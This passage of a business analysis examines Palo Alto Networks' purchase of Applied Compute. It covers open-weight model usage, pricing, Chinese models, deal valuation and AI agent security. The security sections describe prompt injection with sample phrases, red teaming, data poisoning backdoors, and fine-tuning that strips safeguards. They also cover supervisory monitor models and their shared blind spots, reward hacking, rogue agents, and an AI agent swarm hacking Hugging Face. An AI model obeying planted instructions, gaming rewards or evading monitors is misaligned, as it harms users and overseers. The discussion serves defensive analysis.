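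OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, fits less well. Open-weight models already handled about a third of its tokens in late 2025, according to NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, so its starting point was far above 5%. It is also a small and unusual sample, carrying only an estimated 1–2% of the world's tokens and leaning towards open models by design, according to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026). Dataconomy adds that free promotions have inflated some models' token counts there.

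Vercel's customers aren't typical of large companies either. Consumer products accounted for 43% of its tokens in June, and only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production. DeepSeek overtook Google in July mainly through consumer-facing work such as personal assistants, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume*. A popular chat app can use more tokens than hundreds of insurers, so a few such apps can shift Vercel's total substantially.

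Vercel's counting method further weakens the link to Arora's argument. For its June shares, Vercel counted as open-weight only the tokens handled by four Chinese developers that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. These customers probably chose the models for their price. They sent their prompts to the developer's service, as they would with OpenAI, so they got none of the privacy that Arora gives as the reason for using open weights.

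The method leaves out open-weight models that other companies host, and no gateway records usage of models that a customer runs privately. But gateways also don't record usage of closed models that companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider, which is how many large companies get them. The true open-weight share of large companies' tokens is therefore probably well below 60%.

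Older evidence about business customers supports the same conclusion. In August 2025, The Information reported that revenue figures from the data company Snowflake showed businesses still favoured models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to the blogger kcalhoon, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that those three received 88% of companies' spending on models. Both findings predate the surge in open-weight use in 2026.

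The evidence that companies use several models is much stronger. In another edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, high-volume workloads used more than 30 different models on average, and customers showed no loyalty to particular open-weight developers. This supports Arora's prediction of a mix. But a company that spends $5 million a year on Claude and $5,000 on a small open-weight model for sorting emails would also be running a mix, and it would be a poor sales prospect for Applied Compute.

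### Tokens and money

Open-weight models are usually cheaper, so their share of spending is much lower than their share of tokens:

share of spending = (s × p) ÷ (s × p + 1 − s)

Here s is the open-weight share of tokens, and p is the average price of an open-weight token divided by that of a closed one. If open-weight models process 60% of tokens at a tenth of the price, they account for 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.4), or about 13%, of spending.

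Vercel's figures for the summer of 2026 are close to this. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives the August figures. The last column shows the price ratio, calculated by working backwards through the formula.

| Month | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Open-weight price relative to closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | just under 4% | about a tenth |
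| July | 36% | nearly 9% | about a sixth |
| August | 56% | 14% | about an eighth |

The spending column supports Arora's argument better than his own figure does, because the open-weight share of spending more than tripled in two months, though it is still small. Vercel calculates spending from published prices, so its figures don't account for any discounts that large customers negotiate.

The average price of a token on the gateway fell by 23.2% in August, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). A shift toward open-weight models could have caused this drop even if no supplier cut its prices. If open-weight tokens cost 15% as much as closed ones throughout, a rise in their share from 36% to 56% would lower the average by about a quarter.

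The price difference depends on how one measures it. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026) compared 358 models on OpenRouter and found that closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much, with no clear change in the gap since 2023. At that ratio, open models handling 60% of tokens would bring in 21% of the money. But the comparison gives every model equal weight, while customers send most of their open-weight traffic to a few very cheap models. DeepSeek V4 Flash alone handled nearly a fifth of Vercel's tokens in July.

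Arora expects the AI industry's yearly revenue from tokens to pass $1 trillion by 2029 and sees an opportunity worth hundreds of billions of dollars in serving open-weight models to companies. If open-weight models handled 60% of all tokens at a tenth of the price of closed models, they would bring in about $130 billion of that $1 trillion. To reach even $200 billion, they would need to handle about 71% of tokens. They already handle close to that share on Vercel's gateway, but they would need a similar share across the whole market, and Palo Alto Networks would split the revenue with every other company that hosts them.

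A supplier can still grow quickly by selling cheap tokens. OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as Chinese open-weight models took over half of its traffic, according to *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026). Its total revenue still grew by 29% a month because customers used many more tokens. But OpenRouter only passes requests on, while Palo Alto Networks would also have to pay for the chips that process its customers' requests.

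### The case for closed models

Companies pay more for models when mistakes are expensive. Anthropic received 61% of spending on Vercel's gateway in June, with 32% of the tokens. Its share of spending was at least 72% for coding agents, back-office agents and app generation, which Vercel considers the uses where errors cost most. The insurer's claims agent would be a back-office agent, a category whose tokens cost nearly three times the gateway's average. If a better model prevented one wrong payment of $200,000, it would save about nine times the insurer's $22,000 yearly bill for simple claims.

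Before the surge, Tunguz (2025) found that even very large price differences shifted only part of demand, and that closed developers kept their pricing power for critical work. The summer's figures suggest that customers have become more willing to switch, though mostly for cheap, high-volume jobs.

These purchases also cast doubt on the first step of Arora's argument. Companies that use coding agents already send closed models their source code, which is among the most private things they own. They rely on contracts that limit what the model's developer may do with the data. Many also use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, where they may already keep their records. Since 2025, Google has offered its closed Gemini models for customers' own data centres, including on machines with no internet connection. An insurer that says it can never use a closed model on its claims files may be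 able to do so under the right contract.

Closed developers sell customisation too, as OpenAI did to Harvey. The customer can't take such a model elsewhere, but doesn't need staff who can write a grader or read a training log. For a company with a small AI team, a closed model with good instructions and access to the right documents is often the sensible place to start.

Most companies haven't made this choice yet. Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' chief product and technology officer, said on the call that coding was the first use of AI to become fairly common in production. He said most other uses were still experiments or pilots, and companies held them back because they weren't sure the systems were secure and accurate. Custom training could improve accuracy, as Harvey's results suggest, but companies could also get better accuracy by waiting for the next closed model.

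### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models were roughly four months behind the best closed ones in September 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares them on two indexes that each combine many tests into one score. On Artificial Analysis' index, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. The best open model was three points behind the leader and cost 60% as much. On Epoch AI's index, the gap was five points, but it has averaged eight, or about four months of progress.

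Mozilla also used data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems on tasks of different lengths. METR measures how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla estimates that open models reach a given length 4.4 months after closed ones. The length that closed models can handle has doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)) as open models can. When the best closed model can manage twelve-hour tasks, the best open one can manage tasks of about seven hours.

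This gap might not matter to the insurer on ordinary household claims, which take a person much less than seven hours to settle. But an agent that orders payments needs to succeed far more than half the time, and models are that reliable only on much shorter tasks, so the insurer might notice the difference on harder claims.

Open models' task length has been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This forecast is fragile because it extends two short trends and the lead changes in jumps. Open models have never taken a clear lead (Tunguz, 2026). In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, both stronger closed models, so the gap was probably wider in early December than Mozilla found in September.

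The best open models cost much more than the cheapest ones. Tunguz calculated in July that the median leading open-weight model cost only about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about 90% less. To get nearly the best performance at a tenth of the price, a company would therefore have to train a small model for a narrow task, which is the argument for using Applied Compute. It could also use a cheap model for easy work and a closed one for the rest, which requires a router but no training.

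### Where open weights come from

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. They include Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, Alibaba's Qwen, and DeepSeek's models. Applied Compute started from versions of GLM for its published work with Harvey and Mercor. Palo Alto Networks, an American security company with many government customers, is therefore buying a business whose best-documented results depend on Chinese models.

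Governments and companies have so far mostly restricted Chinese services, not downloaded weights. In early 2025, Australia barred DeepSeek's products from government devices, and Texas barred DeepSeek's app from state devices. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told American senators that May that his company didn't let employees use the app, although it was offering a DeepSeek model on its own cloud. The two policies are consistent because only the app sends data to DeepSeek. The United States also put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on a trade blacklist in January 2025, which restricts American exports to the company but doesn't forbid Americans to download GLM.

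The political pressure grew in 2026. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3 at about a third of the price of Claude Fable 5, with nearly the same benchmark results, according to AI to ROI (2026). Investors sold shares in AI infrastructure companies, and Moonshot was accused of illegally distilling Anthropic's technology by training on a stronger model's answers. Washington debated a ban that summer but decided against it, Mozilla reports.

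On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

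If the official is right, American developers could widen the four-month gap with Chinese models by blocking distillation. A ban on Chinese models would affect customers more directly. Nobody can recall weights that a company has already downloaded, but a government could forbid its suppliers to use them. An insurer's claims model is still a version of GLM after post-training, so a broad enough rule would cover it.

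Companies that want to avoid this risk have more choice than they did a year ago:

- Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative. The Rundown AI reported that it passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two other coding tests.
- The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, in late October.
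- Thinking Machines released Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, in July. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use.
- Meta offers Muse Spark Open.
- Nvidia has its Nemotron models, which Applied Compute already trains for customers.

For now, a company that rules out Chinese models probably gives up some performance. Post-training might make up the difference on a narrow task, but the same training would also improve a Chinese model. If the insurer had to drop GLM, it could reuse its graders and corrected claims to train Nemotron or Large 4, though it would need another training run.

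### What sovereign deployment adds

American closed models carry political risk as well. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and an American export-control directive covering the model took effect three days later. Anthropic suspended access to comply, and customers couldn't use the model again until 1 July. An insurer that had moved its claims processing to Fable 5 in the first week would have had to find a replacement at once. With an open-weight model on its own machines, it could have kept working.

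This continuity is one of the main reasons governments and regulated firms want a sovereign environment. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025, requires them to plan how they would leave a supplier that supports a critical function. That plan is much easier to write if the firm holds the model's weights.

Control over versions helps too. A regulator may ask in 2029 why the insurer rejected a claim in 2027. If the insurer has kept the weights, the harness and the records of that claim, it can rerun the same model on the claim. If the model was closed, its developer may have retired that version by then.

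Storing data locally gives it less protection than buyers may assume. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a company under their jurisdiction, such as Palo Alto Networks, to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. If Palo Alto Networks ran a model in Frankfurt for a German ministry and could read the prompts, an American court could order it to hand them over. To prevent this, the ministry would need to operate the system itself or hold the only encryption keys. Arora says the controls will be "strictly in the hands of the enterprise", and for this kind of customer the contract and the technical design would have to ensure this.

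A sovereign environment also costs more. The customer has to pay for chips that may stand idle at night, keep spares in case some fail, and employ people to run them. For most private companies, a closed-off section of a public cloud is probably enough. Governments, defence contractors, banks and hospitals are the most likely to pay for a sovereign environment.

Those customers are also among the most likely to refuse Chinese weights, and some outside the United States may be wary of an American operator. Mozilla describes how a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Few governments will go that far, but a European ministry could run Mistral's Large 4 on its own machines and hire Palo Alto Networks only to train and secure it. Palo Alto Networks would then earn fees for that work but nothing from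 the tokens the model generates.

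## Why does a security company want to train models?

Palo Alto Networks could make money from open-weight models without training any, by selling security for them. Its Prisma AIRS product already secures models that other companies trained. Arora's second argument for the purchase is that this protection won't be enough once AI agents can act inside a company's systems, because an outsider can't tell whether an agent is misbehaving without knowing how it should behave.

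Arora told analysts that incidents with rogue agents in 2026 had shown how hard it is to foresee everything an agent might do once it has access to a company's applications. "I cannot go in and intercept and understand somebody else's application," he said, according to Alspach, giving as the reason that his company hadn't trained it. His answer is to have one team train the application and, at the same time, a supervisory model to monitor it. Palo Alto Networks therefore had to start training applications in order to supervise them well.

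Using AI to monitor AI is already common. Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) describes a project that responds to this practice by combining AI with people. Arora's plan is unusual because the same team would train both the monitoring model and the model it monitors.

### From choosing a supplier to buying it

When Palo Alto Networks wanted help training its own AI models, it assessed nine providers and ranked Applied Compute first. Arora said no other team matched its "technical pedigree" in post-training open-weight models. In Alspach's account, he didn't name the other eight or explain the scoring, so outsiders can't check the ranking.

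Custom models suit security work well because much of it is narrow and repetitive, such as sorting alerts or deciding which software flaws to fix first. The amount of work also grows every month. Arora said developers and researchers were disclosing critical flaws at nearly seven times last year's monthly average. A small model trained on a security company's past decisions could do some of this sorting cheaply, and Semgrep already trains models on its own labelled findings.

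But Palo Alto Networks could have hired Applied Compute to do that, as Semgrep did, for far less than $4.5 billion. The price makes sense only if the company also expects to sell training and supervision to its customers. Dina reports that Arora said of that business on the call, "This could be bigger than what we do."

The assessment is weaker support for this larger plan because it compared suppliers that could help a big technology company train its own models. A hospital or an insurer with a small AI team needs different things from a supplier, such as help with messy records and a platform its staff can use.

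### What Prisma AIRS does now

Prisma AIRS checks a model before a company uses it, attacks it to find weaknesses, and inspects its traffic once it is running. Palo Alto Networks acquired much of this technology. In July 2025 it completed its purchase of Protect AI, a startup that secured AI models and applications (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). In 2026 it bought Portkey, whose gateway it is building into Prisma AIRS, according to Palo Alto Networks' *AI Security*.

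The first check is on the model's files. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS* product page lists tampering, malicious scripts and deserialization attacks among the threats the scanner looks for. Deserialization means converting a stored file back into a form a program can use. Some older model file formats can contain code that runs during this step, so just opening a malicious file can give an attacker control of the machine.

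The next step is red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The software might send the insurer's claims agent thousands of invented letters, some telling the agent to ignore its instructions or reveal another policyholder's address. The insurer can then fix the weaknesses before real policyholders write in.

Once the agent is in use, a firewall inspects what goes into and comes out of the model. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma AIRS* documentation, the firewall looks for prompt injections, leaks of sensitive data, harmful output such as malware or dangerous links, and attempts to overload the model. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads, such as white text in a PDF that says "approve this claim".

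Version 3.0, released in March 2026, extended the product to agents. According to Converge Digest's *Palo Alto Networks Expands AI Security Stack*, the new version finds agents running in the cloud, in subscription software, on employees' computers and in their browsers. It then maps how each agent is built and tests it for weaknesses. A central gateway for controlling agents while they run was still in limited preview then.

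All these checks look for problems that are much the same at every company, so Palo Alto Networks can develop one malware detector, for example, and sell it to thousands of customers. An agent that breaks only its owner's rules is much harder to catch this way.

### A refund that breaks the insurer's rules

Suppose the insurer lets an agent refund premiums. A policyholder who paid $1,200 for a year cancels after four months, and the agent refunds $800 for the remaining eight. But the insurer doesn't give refunds to anyone who has made a claim during the year, and this policyholder received $5,000 for a burst pipe in the second month.

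The traffic looks normal because a real customer has logged in, the agent has used a permitted tool, and the money is going to the account that paid the premium. The firewall finds no hidden instruction, leaked record or malware, so it lets the payment through.

A purpose-trained supervisory model could check the proposed refund before the payment goes out. The harness pauses the agent and sends the supervisor the conversation, the policy, the claims history and the proposed refund. The supervisor has trained on many proper and improper refunds, and it estimates a 97% probability that this one breaks the rules. The insurer has set the limit at 80%, so the harness holds the payment for an employee to check.

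The supervisor could also prevent false alarms. A refund of $2,400 on a $1,200 policy looks like fraud, but it is correct if the insurer charged the customer three times by mistake. A general security product might block it, while a supervisor with the billing records and the insurer's rules could let it through.

The insurer wouldn't need a model for the no-refund rule alone, because a few lines of code in the payment system could enforce it more cheaply and reliably. A supervisory model is more useful where applying the rule requires judgment. For example, a customer might ask for a backdated refund because she sold the house in March, and attach a sales contract with a slightly different address. A person or a model then has to read the contract and decide whether it is for the same house.

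If the supervisor reads each day's claims files once, it also adds $60 a day to the claims agent's $174, an increase of roughly a third. The insurer's simple claims model costs the same $60. If Palo Alto Networks ran both the supervisor and the claims agent, it would be paid for the tokens used by each.

### The security risks of open weights

A company that downloads an open-weight model takes over some of the security work that the developer of a closed model would do. The company usually knows little about how the model was trained. Palo Alto Networks (2025) named model manipulation, prompt injection and data poisoning among the threats to AI systems when it agreed to buy Protect AI. Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves.

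Poisoning a model may take only a few hundred documents. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published tests on models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to make any of the models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. Gibberish is fairly harmless, and the researchers didn't establish whether the same number would work for more dangerous behaviour or much larger models.

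Closed models also train on text from the internet, so they share this risk, but the developer of a closed model can investigate and correct a problem for every customer at once. The insurer has to test its own copy and replace it if something is wrong.

Somebody may also tamper with a model after its release. Anyone can upload an altered copy to a site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models. Protect AI reported in April 2025 that it had scanned about 1.4 million collections of model files there and found unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models, or nearly 4%. "Suspicious" is a broad category, and most of the flagged models were probably not malicious.

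The insurer can avoid altered copies by comparing a file's digital fingerprint with the one the developer published. A match shows that the file is unaltered, but not that the original is safe. A file scanner can find a malicious script, but not a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor is part of billions of ordinary-looking numbers. The insurer would have to look for a backdoor by testing how the model behaves.

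Government tests have found large differences in how well models resist attack. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American government's standards agency, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

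That second result matters more to the insurer, whose agent reads letters from strangers all day. But the American models in the evaluation included gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, so publishing the weights doesn't have to mean weak safeguards. The DeepSeek models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

Further training can weaken a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 with Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. After they trained it on a widely used set of harmless instructions, the share of harmful requests it answered in full rose from 0.3% to about 16%. The insurer could similarly weaken its model's safeguards by training it on ordinary claims letters.

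Deliberate training can remove the safeguards much more thoroughly. In *GRP-Obliteration* (2026), Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, to reward models for complying with a harmful request. Training on a single prompt, which asked for a fake news article that could cause panic, raised the attack success rate on gpt-oss-20b from 13% to 93% across a test with 44 categories of harm, most of them unrelated to fake news.

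These results are a good reason to buy training and security testing together. Whoever trains the claims model should run the same safety tests before and after training, and repeat them whenever the insurer updates the model. Palo Alto Networks could make its existing red teaming part of every training run without needing a new supervisory model.

Finally, the developer of a downloaded model normally can't see whether anyone misuses it. Anthropic or OpenAI, by contrast, can look for customers who use their closed models to write malware, and can close their accounts. If an employee used the insurer's downloaded claims model to write convincing fake letters to policyholders, only the insurer or its security supplier could notice.

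### What the training team knows

The team that trains an agent has useful material for training the agent's supervisor. If the insurer's model attempts each of 2,000 claims eight times, one pass produces 16,000 graded attempts. Many are failures, which are hard to collect from a working system because the insurer tries to prevent them. The team also has the graders, a record of the loopholes the model found, and the adjusters' notes on difficult cases.

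With an open-weight model, the team can also record the model's internal calculations, which researchers have used with some success to detect unwanted behaviour. Customers of a closed model normally see only the text it produces.

However, the insurer could give most of this material, including its refund rules, graders and failed attempts, to another supplier and ask that supplier to train the supervisor. If the insurer owns the weights, it could hand those over too. Arora is right that an outsider needs to know how an application should behave, but the outsider doesn't need to have trained the application.

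A 2026 investigation shows how much an outsider can do with good records. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and Hall and Thompson call its report remarkably thorough.

METR also spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence, or about $300 per transcript, although some of the money went on 1.2 million file fragments from a message board that the agents had used. METR still had doubts about whether the models had described the agents' actions correctly. A supervisor that has to approve a refund in seconds can't spend anything like this much on each case, so knowledge gained in training would be more valuable to it than it was to METR.

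The training team knows what it meant to reward, but because of reward hacking, it still has to study the finished agent to learn how the agent behaves, just as an outsider would.

### Shared mistakes

If one team trains both the agent and its supervisor, the main danger is that both models may learn the same mistake. Suppose the person who writes the refund grader doesn't know about the rule against refunding people who have claimed before. The agent gets full marks for these refunds, so it learns to make them. If the team trains the supervisor on the same grades, the supervisor learns to approve them.

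In a hypothetical case, the agent makes 1,000 refunds a month and gets 20 wrong, ten of them because of a mistake in the grader. A supervisor from the same team catches nine of the other ten but none of those caused by the grader, so 11 wrong refunds go out. An outside supervisor knows less about the insurer and catches only 60% of errors, but it does so whatever their cause, so eight go out.

The outside supervisor would probably be more annoying to use. If it wrongly stops 5% of the 980 correct refunds, staff have to check 49, compared with about ten if the better-informed supervisor stops 1%. With both, only about four wrong refunds would get through, as long as the supervisors' remaining mistakes were unrelated. The insurer therefore gains most from a second supervisor that makes different mistakes from the first.

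One team could reduce the overlap by starting the supervisor from a different base model. This would help with errors from the base model, such as those caused by a poisoned training set, but not with a rule the team has misunderstood. For that, the insurer would need adjusters who had no part in the training to write a separate set of test refunds.

### Checking its own work

Palo Alto Networks would also have a financial interest in what the supervisor finds. Every refund the supervisor stops is a possible mistake by an agent the company trained. If it stopped 50 a month, the insurer might ask for its money back or hire another firm to train the agent. Raising the limit from 80% to 95% would reduce the number of alarms and make both products look better until the insurer discovered the mistaken refunds that the supervisor had let through.

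Other industries have rules for this kind of conflict. Since 2002, American law has barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to listed companies whose accounts they audit. In 2011, American banking regulators issued guidance calling for models to be validated by people independent of their development. An insurer that followed the same principle could still buy both models from Palo Alto Networks, but it would choose the limit itself and have someone else test the supervisor.

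The company has reasons to be strict, too. It depends on its reputation as a security supplier, and after a serious failure it could lose firewall contracts worth much more than one claims agent. When it supplies both models, it also can't blame another supplier. These are reasonable arguments for trusting the company's motives, but they don't help with mistakes it hasn't noticed.

Arora's claim that Palo Alto Networks can't understand an application somebody else trained also creates a problem for its existing business, because Prisma AIRS monitors such applications. Eight months before Arora made that claim, at the launch of Prisma AIRS 3.0, company executive Anand Oswal named "unpredictable runtime behaviors" among the risks that agents bring, according to Help Net Security's *Palo Alto Networks’ Prisma AIRS 3.0 closes visibility gaps*.

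The two positions are consistent if Prisma AIRS handles attacks that are similar everywhere and the new supervisors handle each customer's own rules. But Arora also expects companies to keep using closed models for part of their work, and Palo Alto Networks can't train those. It would have to supervise them using the customer's rules and records, as any other outside supplier could. Either that works well, in which case the company didn't need to buy a training business to supervise agents, or a large part of what its customers run will remain poorly supervised.

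As of early December 2026, Palo Alto Networks had not released a supervisory model trained together with the application it monitors, published test results for one, or publicly answered the objection about independence. A fair test would give an outside team the same rules, records and graded attempts as the team that trained the agent, then compare the two teams' supervisors on refunds that neither had seen. The test should include some of the original grader's mistakes, which a supervisor from the same team is most likely to miss.

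## What is the price, and why did it rise by more than a third in weeks?

Palo Alto Networks has agreed to pay $4.5 billion in new shares, valued at $337.16 each. According to secwatch.observer, that figure is a 15-day volume-weighted average price (VWAP), in which each trade counts in proportion to its size. If 3 million shares trade at $330 and 1 million at $350, the VWAP is $335, rather than the simple average of $340.

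Averaging over 15 days stops either side from gaining much from one unusual day. Riley reports that Palo Alto Networks' shares rose nearly 10% on 18 November, before the market closed and the company announced the deal. The file name of the company's filing includes the date 17 November, so the two sides probably agreed the terms before that rise.

Dividing $4.5 billion by $337.16 gives about 13.35 million new shares. Palo Alto Networks had 821 million shares outstanding on 11 November, so the purchase would increase the total by 1.6%. An investor who owns 1% of the company today would own about 0.98% afterwards. *Palo Alto Networks to Acquire Applied Compute for Secure AI Models* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) puts the company's market value at $275 billion, and $4.5 billion is also 1.6% of that.

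The dilution is small. Palo Alto Networks earned $482 million in its latest quarter, or 57 cents a share, and another 13.35 million shares would have reduced earnings per share by about one cent. Applied Compute's costs could reduce them further.

The company also extended its $1 billion share buyback programme to the end of 2027. At the deal price, $1 billion would buy about 3 million shares, less than a quarter of the 13.35 million it plans to issue. Buying back all the new shares would cost $4.5 billion, which would in effect mean paying cash for Applied Compute.

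The $4.5 billion price is subject to adjustments, which in purchases of private companies usually depend on how much cash and debt the company has at closing. They could matter more than usual here because Applied Compute has just raised $350 million.

### If the share price changes before closing

The sellers won't receive their shares until the deal closes. By then a share may be worth much more or less than $337.16. An agreement can fix the number of shares, in which case the value of the payment moves with the market, or it can fix the value and let the number change. The filing summary doesn't specify which method the companies chose. The difference could be large:

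| Share price at closing | Payment if the number of shares is fixed | New shares if the value is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| $270 | $3.60 billion | 16.7 million (2.0% of those outstanding) |
| $337.16 | $4.50 billion | 13.35 million (1.6%) |
| $364 | $4.86 billion | 12.4 million (1.5%) |
| $405 | $5.41 billion | 11.1 million (1.4%) |

The $364 row is 8% above the deal price, and Palo Alto Networks' shares rose by a little more than 8% in late trading after the announcement. If the price stays at $364 and the number of shares is fixed, Applied Compute's owners will receive $360 million more than the headline $4.5 billion. If the value is fixed instead, Palo Alto Networks will issue about a million fewer shares, which benefits its existing shareholders.

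A fixed number of shares seems more likely, since the companies have already set a price per share. Palo Alto Networks also fixed the number when it bought CyberArk. The terms were $45 in cash and 2.2005 Palo Alto Networks shares for each CyberArk share, according to TelecomTV's *Palo Alto Networks Announces Agreement to Acquire CyberArk, the Identity Security Leader*. Some agreements combine the two methods in a collar, which fixes the number of shares only while the price stays within a set range.

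### Unregistered shares

Palo Alto Networks reported the share issue in the section of its filing on unregistered sales. A company offering shares to the American public normally has to register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission and publish a long document about its business and risks. The law exempts some private sales, including many to a limited group of investors. Buying a startup with a few dozen investors and about 100 employees with shares can often qualify for such an exemption, which saves time.

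The sellers can't immediately sell unregistered shares on the stock market. Under the usual rule for a company that files regular reports, they have to hold the shares for six months. If the deal closes between February and April 2027, they could start selling between August and October. Palo Alto Networks could shorten the wait by registering the shares for resale, as buyers often agree to do.

The companies may also have agreed on restrictions of their own. A lock-up bars shareholders from selling before a certain date, and vesting means employees receive their shares only if they stay. Neither appears in the filing summary, nor do any retention payments for the founders or researchers.

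Even so, some of the $4.5 billion may depend on employees staying. The $3.35 billion that Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay for Chronosphere, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, included "replacement equity awards", according to Security Systems News' *Palo Alto Networks to acquire Chronosphere*. These awards replace shares or options that the old company had promised employees, and they often vest over several years.

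If $500 million of the Applied Compute price took this form, the remaining $4 billion would be only 23% more than the November valuation. The $500 million would be partly pay for future work. Investors can't calculate the true premium without knowing this split.

### From $100 million to $4.5 billion

Applied Compute's valuation began rising quickly before it had a public product. In June 2025, Konrad reported that Victor Lazarte, a partner at the investment firm Benchmark, had led a $20 million round that valued the startup at $100 million. Sequoia and Conviction also invested. Others had already approached the founders about investing at valuations of up to $500 million, and by September the startup was in talks at that valuation, according to The Information.

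| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | $20 million | $100 million, according to unnamed sources | Konrad |
| October 2025 | $80 million, probably including the first $20 million | $500 million to $700 million in press reports | The Information for the lower figure |
| April 2026 | $80 million | $1.3 billion, including the new money | Applied Compute |
| November 2026 | $350 million | $3.25 billion | Riley |

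The first two amounts probably overlap. Applied Compute said in April 2026 that its new $80 million brought the total to $160 million, so it had raised $80 million before then. A separate $20 million would have made the total $180 million. Adding the $350 million from November to the $160 million gives $510 million, consistent with Riley's figure of more than $500 million.

Kleiner Perkins led the April round. Elad Gil, already an investor, led the November round, which included Nvidia, Shopify Ventures and HubSpot Ventures.

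The earliest investors would make many times their money from the sale. Suppose the first $20 million bought a fifth of the company. Later rounds would have reduced that stake to just under 15%, if the October 2025 valuation was $500 million including the new money. At the deal price, the stake would be worth about $660 million, or 33 times the original investment. Shares issued to new employees would lower that return somewhat.

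### A rise of 38% or 25%

The size of the latest rise depends on whether the $3.25 billion valuation includes the $350 million that investors had just put in (post-money) or excludes it (pre-money).

| | $3.25 billion is post-money | $3.25 billion is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value just after the round | $3.25 billion | $3.6 billion |
| November investors' stake | 10.8% | 9.7% |
| Rise to $4.5 billion | 38% | 25% |
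| Value of their $350 million at the deal price | $485 million | $438 million |

These figures assume that every share receives the same price and that the startup issued no more shares after the round. The November investors would gain between $88 million and $135 million, but they can't sell until the deal closes, and perhaps not for another six months after that.

The 38% figure is more likely to be right. Law360's *Latham-Led AI Startup Valued At $3.25B After Funding Round* says the startup reached the $3.25 billion valuation after securing the $350 million, which suggests a post-money figure. Applied Compute also used a post-money figure in April. In August, Open Source For You reported talks at about $3 billion and said it was unclear whether that was pre-money or post-money. If it was pre-money, it fits well with the $2.9 billion left after subtracting $350 million from $3.25 billion.

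Palo Alto Networks is also buying whatever remains of that cash. If all $350 million is left and comes with the company, the business itself costs $4.15 billion. That is 43% more than $2.9 billion, a higher premium than the headline figures give.

Palo Alto Networks is paying 45 times Applied Compute's run-rate revenue of $100 million, while the November round valued the startup at about 32 times that same $100 million. Palo Alto Networks itself trades at about 19 times the revenue it expects for fiscal 2027. Applied Compute's owners would receive 1.6% of the combined company while adding only about 0.7% to its revenue, which makes sense only if their business keeps growing much faster than Palo Alto Networks.

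### The November valuation was already old

The price took at least ten weeks to rise by 38%, rather than two, because investors had probably settled on the earlier valuation long before Applied Compute announced it. Nieva (2026), in *Tre ex ricercatori di OpenAI vogliono rendere l’IA più economica*, reported on 10 September that the startup was seeking $350 million at a $3.25 billion valuation, exactly the terms it announced on 3 November.

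Applied Compute's run-rate revenue had meanwhile doubled, from about $50 million in August to about $100 million in November. The $3.25 billion valuation was 65 times the August figure, while Palo Alto Networks is paying 45 times the November figure. The price therefore fell by almost a third relative to revenue.

The startup's value rose at a similar pace between its earlier rounds. If both valuations are post-money, the value of one Applied Compute share grew to about 2.2 times its earlier level between the April announcement and early September, or roughly 17% a month. Another ten weeks at that rate would have brought the company's value to about $4.7 billion. An investor who expected the trend to continue would therefore not have found $4.5 billion surprising, though a buyer shouldn't simply assume it will continue, since startup valuations can also fall quickly.

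This is the best-supported explanation for the rise because it is based on dated reports of the funding talks and revenue figures from before and after them. Its main weakness is that the revenue figures are unaudited.

### The premium for control

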